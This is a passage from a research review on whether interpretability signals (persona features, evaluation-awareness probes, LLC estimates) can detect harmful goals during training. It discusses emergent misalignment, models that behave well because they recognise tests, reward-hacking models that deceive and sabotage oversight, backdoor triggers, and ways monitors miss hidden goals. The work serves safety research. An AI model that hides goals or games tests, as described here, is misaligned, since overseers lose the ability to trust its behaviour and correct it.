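Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) report the clearest case of an internal measure changing before behavior does, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. They ranked the features by how much their activity had increased, then steered the model with each of the top 1,000 by adding its direction to the activations. Ten of them strongly controlled misalignment. The most effective, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters.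 Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The increase in its activity also perfectly separated the aligned from the misaligned models in their comparison.

They then fine-tuned separate models on sets of 6,000 examples that mixed good and bad answers. The toxic persona feature's activation rose substantially when 5% of the examples (300) were bad, while the misalignment score was still 0%. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad examples (1,500) for health advice and 75% (4,500) for code.

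This large lead is measured in the share of bad data across finished models, so it doesn't show how many steps of warning a developer would get within one training run. The model trained on 5% bad data still passed the test after completing its training, so its raised feature might be a sign of bad data rather than of approaching misbehavior. It might also reflect misbehavior too rare for the 44 test questions to detect.

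One result favors the last reading. Wang and colleagues found that the feature was more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. This model scored 0% on their main misalignment test, but it showed more deception and sabotage of oversight on other tests. The internal measure pointed to a problem that the main test had missed, although other behavioral tests could reveal it.

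To find the toxic persona feature, the researchers needed a test that already elicited the misbehavior. When they ranked features by their change on the fine-tuning data alone, it still came within the top 100, but someone would then have to recognize it among the others. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) suggests this would be difficult. Across four models, it classifies by hand the 200 features that shifted most in each direction, and most had no apparent connection with alignment. Many concerned the structure of prompts and conversations or detected particular tokens. Among the features that did relate to safety, those for refusal, crisis response and empathetic language became weaker.

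Chen and colleagues (2025) developed persona vectors, which are differences between the average activations for responses that show a trait and for responses that don't. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) describe using these vectors in fine-tuning to screen the training data, by measuring how far its activations point along the vector. They also describe adding the vector to the model's activations during training, which reduces the pressure on the model to acquire the trait itself. Screening could give a warning before the first training step, but it only predicts a dataset's effect and can't detect changes in the model as they happen.

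### Recruiting a persona that was already there

Wang and colleagues suggest why fine-tuning on a narrow task can cause broad misalignment. During pretraining, a model learns to represent many kinds of character, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice can then lower the loss by strengthening a malicious character, because such a character would plausibly give that advice. The character's other habits then appear in answers to unrelated questions. They also found that reinforcement learning can cause emergent misalignment, which supports this explanation. A reward is a single number that conveys far less than a written example, so it seems more likely to select an existing character than to specify a new one.

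Two papers from July 2026 tested this idea by removing a persona from the model's activations. Nadaf extracted the persona from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. He gave the model identical responses under two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious, so the difference in activations reflected how the speaker was described. For each of four unrelated domains, including medicine and code, he kept the few directions that captured most of this difference, which together form a subspace. The subspaces for different domains overlapped by 0.513 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.00078 for random ones.

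Drake and Eberstadt worked mainly with a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. They took a single direction from the difference between misaligned and aligned responses, so they needed an already misaligned model to find it. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers in three experiments, each with a control that removed a random direction or subspace instead.

| Experiment | Nothing removed | Persona removed | Random control |
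|---|---|---|---|
| Nadaf: removal throughout fine-tuning on bad advice | 27.7% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Drake and Eberstadt: removal throughout LoRA fine-tuning on insecure code | 4.75% | 1.6% | 4.4% |
| Drake and Eberstadt: removal from a finished model trained on bad medical advice | 21.4% | 9.8% | about 22% |

Nadaf also added the subspace to a model that had not been fine-tuned on harmful data. As he added more of it, the share of misaligned answers rose from zero to 45.4%, while a random vector of the same size had no effect.

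Nadaf's intervention prevented misalignment completely, but the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give, and its score on that task fell from 0.902 to zero. Nadaf acknowledges that the intervention may have removed the capacity to represent a bad character at all. His random control is also weaker than it looks, because it matched the persona subspace in its number of dimensions but not in how much of the model's activity it carried. Removing a few random dimensions out of 5,120 probably removes very little of that activity. Drake and Eberstadt found a smaller effect during training, but their result is in one respect more informative, because their model kept most of its tendency to write insecure code (8.0%, against 10.4% with the random control). They ran that experiment with only one seed.

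Removing the persona after training is less effective. When Nadaf removed the subspace from an already misaligned model as it generated answers, misalignment fell by about 36%. The persona seems to matter more for learning misalignment than for expressing it later, although removing it after training may be a weaker intervention.

There is also evidence that the persona exists before fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt could read their direction in the base model, before any instruction training, with an AUROC of about 0.89. Classifiers with shuffled labels, a standard control for probes, performed at chance. But the base model could not express the persona coherently. When they strengthened the direction, its answers mostly became incoherent instead of misaligned.

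### Where recruitment fails

Training on the same harmful data doesn't always activate the persona. In Drake and Eberstadt's 32-billion-parameter model, LoRA training on insecure code produced misaligned answers 3.4% of the time. Training all the weights on the same data produced them only 0.3% of the time and moved the activations away from the persona. Within LoRA, raising the rank from 1 to 64 cut the misalignment rate from 10.4% to 1.3%. Drake and Eberstadt infer that training can build a dedicated mechanism for writing insecure code only if the weight update isn't too tightly restricted. Otherwise, it relies on the persona, which requires less capacity.

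They used checkpoints to test one alternative, that full training recruits the persona first and suppresses it later. The misalignment rate was 0.75% or lower at every checkpoint, while the rate of insecure code rose from 3.1% at step 11 to 13.9% at step 67. This is good evidence against a large temporary rise in misaligned behavior, though one could have happened and ended before step 11.

Full training does not always prevent broad misalignment. Full training on bad medical advice produced about 22% misaligned answers, and Wang and colleagues found that full training on insecure code does misalign GPT-4o. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that insecure code lies closer to broad misalignment in GPT-4o than in their model, but they cannot measure this.

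Steering against the persona during training can also increase misalignment. In a smaller model with 7 billion parameters, the researchers steered the activations away from the persona throughout full training on bad medical advice. The misalignment rate roughly doubled, from 24.2% to 49.7%, while steering along random directions left it at or below its usual level. The researchers think training compensated for the steering by strengthening the persona. A developer who detected the right direction and steered against it could therefore make the model more misaligned.

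### Can the first step predict the rest?

If the persona is already present when fine-tuning starts, its influence might be measurable before training has changed the model. Nadaf calculated the first step that training on insecure code would take and, for each test question, how far that step would shift the model's preference from an aligned answer toward a misaligned one. These calculated shifts correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the actual shifts at later checkpoints, the last at step 375.

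The forecast mostly identifies which questions are easy to shift under any training, even though it appears to give a lead of hundreds of steps, much longer than any Nghiem and colleagues found. The first step on ordinary, harmless chat pointed toward misaligned answers more strongly than the first step on insecure code did. When Nadaf presented the same code as educational, the first step pointed that way about 7% less strongly than it did for the insecure version. After training, however, models trained on the educational version gave misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for models trained on the insecure version. An auditor could not have identified the dangerous run from the first-step measurement alone.

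Drake and Eberstadt's related predictor measures how much the training loss depends on the persona. It correctly ranked four harmful datasets by how much misalignment they caused, though a random ranking would be correct one time in 24. They took the measurement at the end of training, so it gives no advance warning.

### Formed or selected?

Many developmental interpretability methods look for structure as it forms. If fine-tuning selects a persona that already exists in the model, these methods could miss the change that makes the model broadly misaligned.

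A probe retrained at each checkpoint to detect the malicious persona would already do well on the base model, and its accuracy might hardly change as the model became misaligned, because the persona was detectable from the start. Fine-tuning changes how active the persona is on ordinary questions. The toxic persona feature and the trait directions both track this kind of activity, but measuring it requires a direction fixed in advance, which brings back the problem of drift.

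Changes in the weights may be equally hard to spot. In the misaligned models that Nadaf examined, only 0.3% of the weight change lay along the persona's direction. Preventing the weights from changing in that direction barely affected misalignment, which was 26.6% instead of 26.7%. Fine-tuning can evidently make the model use the persona without moving the weights much in the persona's direction.

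The LLC also has no special degeneracy to detect in the directions associated with the persona. Nadaf measured how the loss rises as the weights move along these directions and found that it rises with the square of the distance, as it does along random directions. The persona directions had about seven times the total curvature of random ones, but the LLC ignores curvature. This doesn't settle how a whole-model LLC would behave during fine-tuning.

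Monitoring known directions instead works only for dispositions that someone has already characterised, and it isn't clear how many directions a monitor would need. Nadaf describes one structure that the domains share, but Drake and Eberstadt found much less in common between the personas from four kinds of harmful data. After correcting for the general shape of the activations, the similarity was 0.27 between code and medicine and between 0.03 and 0.12 for the other pairs, on a scale where 1 means identical. The two papers measure overlap differently, so both descriptions could be accurate. If the personas overlap as little as Drake and Eberstadt found, though, a monitor built from insecure code might miss misalignment that came from financial advice.

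The persona presumably formed during pretraining, and a study of pretraining checkpoints might show when. Its formation would be a poor warning sign, because any model trained on enough fiction and court reporting can probably represent an embezzler, and almost all such models do bookkeeping harmlessly. If fine-tuning then made one of them behave like an embezzler, a detector would need to catch a change in how the model used that representation, which might happen within a few dozen steps. It is unknown whether a goal of controlling the payments years from now would arise in the same way, since a persona that shapes single answers may not include a plan that lasts beyond them.

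## Would internal signals stay reliable after a model learns to recognise tests?

Researchers have so far validated internal signals against behavior. For example, Bush and colleagues checked the plans they decoded from the Sokoban agent against its moves. Once a model behaves well because it recognises tests, researchers would need other evidence that the signals are reliable.

### What a model controls

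The best reason to expect internal signals to stay reliable is that a model has much less control over its internals than over its answers. A model that recognises a test can change its answers, but it can't change its LLC in the same way. An LLC estimate compares the model's loss with the losses of hundreds of slightly altered copies. Those losses depend on the parameters and on the data, which the researcher chooses and which can be ordinary text that gives the model no test to recognise.

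Activations change with the prompt, so a probe's reading can differ between a test and ordinary use. But the model computes its answer from those activations. If the bookkeeper whose goal is the payments behaves well because it suspects an audit, both the suspicion and the goal must influence the computation somewhere. Rewarding accurate accounts doesn't push the model to hide that influence from a probe.

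In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda, who works on mechanistic interpretability at Google DeepMind, argues against relying on this asymmetry. However, a reader's comment on the post strengthens the case for it. AI companies put far more effort into making their products' answers sound friendly than researchers do with their experimental models. The internals of real products might therefore be more faithful, relative to their outputs, than laboratory results suggest.

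This argument suggests that deliberate interference is less likely, but problems with calibration, coverage and drift could make readings wrong even if the model hid nothing. Training pressure can also affect a signal, whether or not the model knows about it.

### Recognition that goes unmentioned

Heidari and colleagues made the most direct comparison of internals with outputs, looking at test recognition itself. They studied six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, using 16 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but in one the model was talking to a real user and in the other to an AI evaluator. At each layer, the researchers took the difference in average activations between the two kinds of prompt as a direction and scored new prompts along it. They then checked whether the scores separated prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark, from real users' requests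 to ChatGPT.

In every model, at least one layer had an AUROC above 0.7. AUROC here is the chance that the probe ranks a random test above a random ordinary request, so guessing gives 0.5. A value of 0.7 is modest. If the two sets of scores form equally wide bell curves, a probe with that AUROC that catches 90% of the tests will also flag about 70% of ordinary requests. Results also varied between layers, and several layers in the Olmo models tended to rank ordinary requests above tests.

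The models rarely mentioned being tested. Each answered 1,000 MASK prompts three times, and GPT-5.4 scored every answer from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (adapting strategically to a test). At least 93.9% of each model's answers scored 0. The scoring was cautious because GPT-5.4 was told to choose the lower score when in doubt.

Heidari and colleagues also compared the two measures prompt by prompt, and the rank correlation never exceeded 0.19 in size. In four of the six models, the strongest correlation was weaker than the strongest one from random directions. The probe therefore barely predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention a test. Models may often recognise tests without mentioning them, but the probe may instead be responding to some other feature of MASK prompts, so these results don't establish that it detected silent recognition.

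Steering gives some support to the first explanation. When Heidari and colleagues pushed activations toward the evaluation side, the average score for stated awareness rose by up to about 0.2 in Olmo3-32B and 1.5 in Qwen3-8B, so the direction is related to tests in some way. However, amplifying a concept can make a model talk about it even if the model doesn't normally use that concept to recognise a test. The study makes it plausible that internal readings can reveal what outputs omit, but it doesn't establish that this probe can detect whether a model has recognised a particular test.

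### Is there a clean period before awareness?

Carlsmith's argument about timing suggests looking for harmful goals before a model understands its position. Researchers could also use that period to calibrate internal signals against the model's behavior, which would still be informative. The results for Olmo 3, a family of models with openly released checkpoints, cast doubt on whether such a period exists.

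Olmo's developers pretrain a base model, fine-tune it on example answers, train it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and finally use reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. Heidari and colleagues found that the probe already separated the two kinds of prompt in the base models. It separated them better after fine-tuning on example answers, and the probe's direction barely changed after that. Directions from any two of the later stages had a cosine similarity of at least 0.998, where 1 means identical directions. The base model's direction was less similar to the later ones, at 0.72 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.83 in the 32-billion-parameter model.

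If the base model already recognises tests, the clean period ends before fine-tuning begins. A base model learns to predict text about exams and evaluators as well as text about customers, so it needs to represent the difference, but it may never apply the idea of a test to itself. Bharadwaj and Kirk provide some evidence that it seldom does. They gave five pretraining checkpoints 444 harmful requests, eight times each, and even at the last checkpoint only about 1.2% of the written reasoning mentioned a possible test. This measurement is imperfect because the model completed the expected reasoning format only 68% of the time at that checkpoint.

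Any clean period in Olmo probably ended soon after pretraining. Bharadwaj and Kirk found that stated awareness of being tested was already substantial during fine-tuning on example answers, and they attribute this mostly to the data. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote those answers, and 21% of its answers to 6,735 safety prompts mentioned that the prompt might be a test. Olmo therefore learned to express this suspicion before its reinforcement learning began.

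A developer could remove those answers from the data, but the model might then recognise tests just as often and say so less. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* similarly warns that every available fix risks making awareness less visible rather than less common. This may have happened when Olmo was trained on preferred and rejected answers. Stated awareness fell sharply at that stage in Bharadwaj and Kirk's study, while the direction that Heidari and colleagues measured stayed almost the same. The two studies used different prompts, though, and Heidari and colleagues saw no such fall in the 32-billion-parameter model.

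### Format or context?

Benchmarks tend to consist of multiple-choice questions and neat word problems, whereas users write more loosely. A probe that separates benchmark prompts from users' prompts may therefore have learned only what a benchmark looks like. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) tested this on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters by varying the format and source of prompts independently. Devbunova trained the standard probe on only benchmark questions and users' requests, and the paired probe on all four kinds of prompt in the table. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as a test.

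| Prompts | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Users' requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Users' requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe evidently responded to layout, since rewriting users' requests in an academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect on it. Devbunova concludes that probes can isolate a prompt's context only if their training data separate context from format.

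This result undermines the usual way of training these probes, but some of the 94.5% may be correct readings of the model. A question with four lettered options looks like a test regardless of who wrote it, and a model could reasonably classify it as one. To predict the model's behavior, an auditor needs to know how the model classifies the prompt, which may not match the prompt's actual source. The paired probe's perfect score on dialogue lines is suspicious for a related reason. A single opening line gives little indication that it belongs to a benchmark, so the probe may have learned the style of that dataset instead.

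Heidari and colleagues avoided part of this problem by training on pairs with matching style and content. But their test compared MASK with requests to ChatGPT, which differ in topic, style and length. Any of these differences could have contributed to the AUROC.

Larger models may rely less on format and more on context to recognise tests. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters to classify prompts as tests or real use and explain why. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, over 90% of the reasons concerned formatting or artificial-looking details. In models with closer to 12 billion, about 60% did, and about 35% involved remembering a benchmark or working out the prompt's purpose.

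The study also used integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each token contributed to a model's classification. The top 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the signal in Phi-3 Mini and about 45% in the larger Phi-3 Medium, so the larger model seems to take more of the prompt into account. But this comparison involves only two models, a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, and the results don't directly show what a probe detects. They suggest that a probe for test recognition is more likely to pick up format in a small model, so a probe's success in a small model is a poor guide to how it will do in larger ones.

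*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports that probes separate test prompts from ordinary ones better as models grow from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers scored each model by how far the AUROC was from 0.5 at its best layer, so a probe that consistently ranked prompts backwards also counted as a success. Larger models usually have more layers, so picking the best one gives them more chances of a high score by luck. The researchers also left out the Qwen models, which didn't follow the trend, and found that a different chat template (the markup around a conversation) substantially lowered the result for GPT-OSS-20B. The trend may be real, but these choices make it unsafe to extrapolate to frontier models.

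### Calibration when behavior stops being a check

Suppose a goal probe fires on 90% of models with a harmful goal and on 5% of harmless ones. A negative result is then 9.5 times as likely from a harmless model as from a harmful one (0.95/0.10). If the probe's detection rate falls to 50% as models become aware of tests, that ratio drops to 1.9. An auditor would see the same negative result in both cases, and good behavior in a recognised test would not reveal that the detection rate had fallen.

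The LLC doesn't require behavioral labels, but researchers have used behavior to interpret it. Hoogland and colleagues connected a stage with induction heads by measuring attention patterns and losses during it. If the LLC rose or a stage boundary appeared late in training while the model kept passing every test, the change might reflect a harmful goal, a useful skill or better recognition of tests.

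Researchers could calibrate internal signals on model organisms, which are models they have trained to have known goals. They could also use internal methods to make behavior informative again. Nanda suggests steering a model so that it no longer represents its situation as an evaluation, then observing what it does. Devbunova reports that Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently under evaluation and found that removing a direction in its activations suppressed the difference.

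This second reply is promising but incomplete, because researchers need to know whether the steering worked. Singh and Chaudhary tried it on 200 prompts that the models confidently took for tests. Steering alone changed the classification to real use 27% of the time on average, and more often in the larger models. Combining it with rewritten prompts raised this to about 70%. When Heidari and colleagues steered toward the deployment side, stated awareness didn't consistently fall, but it started so close to zero that it had little room to.

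If a steered model still behaves well, it may be harmless or it may still suspect a test. Bad behavior is more informative because researchers can check an internal signal against it. In the Apollo and OpenAI study, covert actions became more common once researchers removed the awareness of being tested. An internal signal that matched such an increase would have passed a check that ordinary tests could no longer provide.

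### Goals that the data never engage

Researchers calculate an LLC on particular data and run a probe on particular inputs, so a goal that makes no difference on any of them may leave no trace in either signal. For example, a network with two parameters might have the loss w² + p·u², where u matters only when the model could gain control of the payments and *p* is the share of such cases in the data. The LLC is 1/2 when *p* is zero but 1 when *p* is even slightly above zero, because the LLC is defined in the limit as the loss tolerance goes to zero.

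A practical estimate is much less sensitive. An nβ of 22 and a localization strength of 100 are typical of the settings Hoogland and colleagues used for language models. With these settings, if one case in a thousand involves the payments, u contributes about 0.0002 to the estimate, compared with 0.15 for w. Sampling noise would easily hide u's contribution, so an estimate on ordinary ledgers could miss u entirely, although in theory it accounts for half of the LLC.

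Probes trained to detect tests can still miss some kinds of test. Devbunova ran both the standard and paired probes on 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, and neither probe classified any of them as a test. Yet Nguyen and colleagues (2025), whose work Devbunova discusses, found that their probes consistently flagged safety benchmarks as tests. The two studies trained their probes on different data, which apparently was enough to change what the probes detected.

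Researchers can choose cases that involve the payments and compute a refined LLC or a susceptibility on them, or run a probe on them. This works for goals they have thought of. But scenarios built to tempt a model are also among the easiest to recognise as tests, and the model's activations may then reflect its caution more than its goal. Researchers can avoid this by running probes on real traffic, which takes little enough compute to be practical. The model then has less reason to suspect a test, but researchers have no labels for checking which alarms are right.

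### Drift and training pressure

The Olmo results are fairly encouraging about drift. The direction for test recognition moved substantially when fine-tuning on example answers began, then barely moved through two more stages. A frozen probe from the base model would lose some accuracy. For example, an AUROC of 0.90 would fall to about 0.82 if the direction rotated to a cosine similarity of 0.72 with the original and nothing else changed, assuming bell-shaped scores with equal spread in every direction. A probe frozen after the first fine-tuning stage would lose almost no accuracy.

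However, a network's response to a direction can change even when the direction itself does not. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, Heidari and colleagues found that steering along the direction had a stronger effect at each later stage of training. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the effect was strongest in the base model, weakened after fine-tuning and partly recovered after reinforcement learning. A goal representation could likewise stay in place while the model began to use it for something else.

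When a reader suggested that deployed models might keep learning, Nanda replied that he would expect interpretability tools to break only after further training had used a sizeable fraction of the original compute. Researchers could then refit them. That may be true of tools such as sparse autoencoders, which need no labels. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* showed that probes are more fragile. Refitting a goal probe also requires current labels, so solving drift depends on solving calibration.

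The LLC has an advantage here because it doesn't change when a network stores the same information in a different order and adjusts its next layer to match.

A monitor can lose its validity if developers use it as a training target, because training may improve the monitor's reading without improving what it was supposed to measure. Developers could try to avoid this by using the monitor only for measurement. Internal signals would then have an advantage over outputs, which developers train directly.

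| Difficulty | LLC | Detected transitions | Probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | No labels needed for the estimate, but behavior has guided its interpretation | The LLC curve gives the dates, while other measurements give the meaning | Labels come from behavior, prompts or planted goals |
| Coverage | Almost blind to parameters that rarely affect the loss on the chosen data | Miss changes too small or gradual to produce a plateau on either side | Limited to properties that researchers chose in advance |
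| Drift | Largely unaffected by a rearranged representation | Largely unaffected, but sampling errors can shift the boundaries | Frozen probes can fail, and retrained ones need new labels |
| Training pressure | Expensive to estimate, so an unlikely target | An unlikely target, since boundaries depend on later checkpoints | Cheap, so easier to misuse as a target |

### Nanda's argument and the case for several layers

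Nanda addresses a common argument, which he once accepted, that interpretability offers a highly reliable way to find deception. The reasoning is that a deceptive AI can say whatever people want to hear, but would find it much harder to fake its internal processes. He was responding to Dario Amodei's essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), though he later acknowledged that the strongest version of the claim went beyond what Amodei had written.

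Nanda objects that people who argue this way recognise the flaws of behavioral tests but overlook equally serious flaws in interpretability. Current tools miss some features and misdescribe others, and researchers have no ground truth to check them against. Models also seem to contain many odd, minor heuristics alongside their cleaner structure. He guesses that deception would be part of the cleaner structure, but he isn't sure. A capable model might also learn to make its computations hard for particular tools to interpret.

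The difficulty of proving a negative matters most for hidden goals. Researchers may find evidence of a deceptive mechanism, but if they find none, they can't tell whether it is absent or they missed it. One reader proposed that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run that part and leave out the rest. Another replied that existing explanations account for perhaps 20% to 50% of the small parts of models they address.

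A reader mentioned that Apollo Research had used linear probes to detect strategic deception with 95% to 99% accuracy. Nanda answered that he would be shocked if probes could give more than 99% confidence on unfamiliar data from new generations of models. His standard is demanding, since he suggests that "high reliability" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophic outcome, and he is mainly concerned with systems far more capable than people. He also says that he can't predict what large numbers of AI researchers might discover.

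A researcher comparing checkpoints doesn't have to understand the whole model to notice that it changed, and an alarm gives them something specific to investigate. But if no alarm goes off, they still have to prove that no goal formed.

People who propose interpretability as one layer of evidence, including Nanda, can accept nearly all of this. He recommends probes that take little compute as an initial filter, with more intensive checks when they fire. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he calls himself "a big convert to probes" and asks for a portfolio of methods. In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he explained why his team had moved from trying to understand models completely to methods it could test on practical tasks. He cited Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in a Claude Sonnet model, where simple steering worked better than more complex methods.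 Barez and colleagues also discuss how mechanistic and behavioral evidence can work together.

Adding a probe to a behavioral test helps only to the extent that the probe catches models the test misses. Suppose the test misses 20% of models with a harmful goal and the probe misses 30%. If their errors are independent, only 6% get past both. If the probe misses every model that the test misses, the figure remains 20%. A probe that researchers calibrated on test behavior may come close to this, because they would have labeled as harmless any model that passed by recognising the test. Planted goals provide better labels in this respect, since researchers know which models have the goal even when those models pass.

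## How much weight could these signals carry in a safety case?

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Other safety-critical industries already use them, but *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) calls the debate about safety cases for frontier AI "nascent". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sets out the main arguments a developer can make. If a system is weak enough, the developer can argue that it cannot cause a catastrophe. Once a system has much more dangerous capabilities, the developer has to argue that safeguards will work or that the system won't use those capabilities to cause a catastrophe.

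To argue that a system won't misuse its capabilities, a developer could claim that training left it with no beyond-episode goals. On Carlsmith's account, a model without such a goal can't be scheming, although it could still do harm in other ways. The claim is hard to support because it covers every beyond-episode goal the model might have acquired, including those nobody thought to look for. Anthropic writes in its published sketches of safety cases that the conclusion should ideally be a bound on the probability of catastrophe. An internal signal is therefore useful to the extent that it can change the estimate of that probability.

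### What an alarm and its absence are worth

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that training has given a model a harmful beyond-episode goal. A detector watches the run, and it raises a false alarm in 20% of runs in which no such goal forms. Let p be the prior probability, d the share of harmful goals that the detector catches, and f the false-alarm rate. If no alarm goes off, Bayes' theorem gives

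P(goal | no alarm) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

| Share of harmful goals caught | Probability of a goal after no alarm | Probability of a goal after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.7% | 35% |
| 60% | 5.3% | 25% |
| 20% | 10% | 10% |

In the bottom row, the alarm goes off equally often whether or not a goal has formed, so it provides no information. The results also depend on the prior. If the developer started at 25%, Carlsmith's rough figure for scheming, the probabilities after no alarm would be 2.0%, 14.3% and 25%.

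An alarm is useful even if it raises the probability that a goal has formed only to 25%, because researchers can then return to an earlier checkpoint and run more tests. If there is no alarm, the safety case has to rely on the detector's error rates.

When the detector raises no alarm, the remaining probability of a harmful goal depends more on the miss rate than on the false alarm rate, and the miss rate is harder to measure. If the detector catches 60% of harmful goals, eliminating every false alarm would lower that probability only from 5.3% to 4.3%. Developers can estimate the false alarm rate from ordinary training runs if they assume that most of those runs are harmless. To estimate the miss rate, they need model organisms with hidden goals.

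The rates in the table are invented. Hoogland, Bush, Nghiem and their colleagues don't report such rates for goal formation. Nghiem and colleagues came closest by measuring both misses and false alarms, but their monitor tracked harmful answers that an ordinary test could already reveal.

Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes a tool that translates a model's activations into written explanations. According to MPT Solutions' *Claude was always thinking ahead now we can read it*, a second-hand account, an auditor using the tool in an Anthropic audit uncovered a model's hidden motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% using other interpretability tools. The model was deliberately misaligned, and the auditor had to work out what the motivation was, so these figures are not detection rates for goals in general. If a detector caught only 15% of harmful goals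 and never gave a false alarm, the absence of an alarm would lower the probability of a harmful goal from 10% to 8.6%, and by less if the detector did give false alarms.

### A study that could measure the error rates

As in a prospective test of the LLC, researchers would fix the signal, its settings and the alarm threshold before training many models. In some runs, they would switch at a chosen step to data that taught the bookkeeping model to seek control of the payments. The other models should also change in ways that might fool the detector. They could learn a new skill, adopt a different style, write longer forecasts or acquire a goal that ends within the episode. The people operating the detector should not know which runs included the data that taught the model to seek control.

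Some of the goal changes must be invisible in ordinary behavior, because a safety case most needs to rule those out. For example, researchers could train a model to go after the payments only when its instructions contained a coded phrase. They could find out when the goal formed by testing every checkpoint with the phrase, but would compute the internal signal only on ordinary ledgers without it. Hubinger and colleagues used a similar trigger when they trained models to write insecure code depending on the year in the prompt. Such triggers are artificial, and a goal that depends on a coded phrase may leave different traces from one that a model hides because of what it has learned about its situation. A good result would still show that the signal could detect at least one kind of hidden change.

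The researchers would count misses, false alarms and lead time, which is the number of training steps between the alarm and the first checkpoint at which the secret test reveals the goal. They should count runs instead of checkpoints, because neighboring checkpoints of one model are very similar. Nghiem and colleagues' 468 checkpoints came from only 36 runs.

To show with 95% confidence that a detector catches at least 95% of goal changes, researchers would need 59 runs with a goal change and no misses, or 93 runs with one miss. To lower the probability in the example from 10% to 0.1%, the detector would have to catch about 99.3% of harmful goals, and demonstrating that would take more than 400 runs without a miss. That many runs are feasible for small models but not for frontier models, so a developer would have to assume that error rates measured on small models also apply to large ones.

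A good theory could justify that assumption. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, compares current AI to early steam engines. After a fatal steam vessel explosion in 1817, a parliamentary committee recommended safety valves and pressure tests, well before there was a scientific account of heat and sudden mechanical failure. Hoogland hopes that SLT can provide a similar account for neural networks. But he acknowledges the gap between Bayesian learning and SGD, so at present the theory can't replace measured error rates.

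### Checkpoints, compute and data

An alarm can't go off until the developer has saved and analyzed a checkpoint. In Schreiber and Goldstein's insecure-code runs, broad misalignment appeared within about 40 steps, so a developer who saved a checkpoint every thousand steps would detect such a fast change only after it was complete. Saving checkpoints more often reduces the delay but creates more opportunities for false alarms. With a 1% false-alarm rate at each of 50 checkpoints, about 39% of harmless runs would set off at least one alarm if the errors were independent. Keeping that share at 20% would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.45% at each checkpoint.

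Estimating the LLC frequently during training takes a lot of compute. With the settings that Hoogland and colleagues used for their small language model, estimates at about 13 checkpoints would take as much compute as the entire training run. Using fewer draws would reduce the compute but make the estimates noisier.

Classifiers that read activations need much less compute, and OpenAI already uses them during training. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that inspect a model's activity at every token it generates and pass possible problems to automated investigators. The system adds an estimated 20% to the inference compute it monitors, and OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. The investigators look for signs of misconduct such as unauthorized access, data theft and attempts to bypass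 safeguards. They might miss a bookkeeping model that intended to misuse its access to payments but had not yet had the chance.

Each LLC estimate also requires a sample of data. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own data, so the data change as the model does. If researchers use new data at every checkpoint, a change in the LLC might come from the data instead of the parameters. If they keep the data fixed, they may miss a goal that affects behavior only in situations the model has learned to reach. An outside auditor would need both the saved checkpoints and the data, neither of which companies normally publish for their most capable models.

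### Anthropic's comparisons across training

Anthropic has compared internals from different points in training in at least two of its system cards, the reports it publishes about new models. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* focuses on test recognition. It reports that internal features related to recognizing tests, including one representing "fake or suspicious content", became more active on misalignment tests during post-training, the training that follows pretraining.

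To find out whether the model behaved well because it recognized tests, Anthropic's researchers suppressed various directions related to test recognition in 100 scenarios that tempted it to misbehave. Without suppression, the finished model took no misaligned actions and said more than 80% of the time that it might be facing a test. Suppressing some of the directions raised the rate of misaligned actions to at most 8–9%. Suppressing ten random features produced no misaligned actions.

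Suppression increased misaligned actions by more in an earlier snapshot of the same model, in some cases beyond the 11% or so seen in an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic concluded that test recognition probably accounted for some of the improvement over training, but that the model's behavior had also improved for other reasons.

Applying the same intervention to two snapshots is a good way to separate these explanations, and the random features are a valuable control. But the effect varied between tests. Suppression raised misaligned actions from zero to only a few percent in scenarios about sabotaging research, and had no effect in scenarios about financial crime. The researchers tuned the strength of the intervention by hand and acknowledge that it may sometimes have impaired the model's reasoning.

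In longer simulated conversations, suppression made the model more likely to comply passively with harmful requests, but not more likely to pursue misaligned goals of its own. This is weak evidence against hidden goals, since a scheming model might still have suspected a test after suppression, or seen no way to advance its goal in those conversations.

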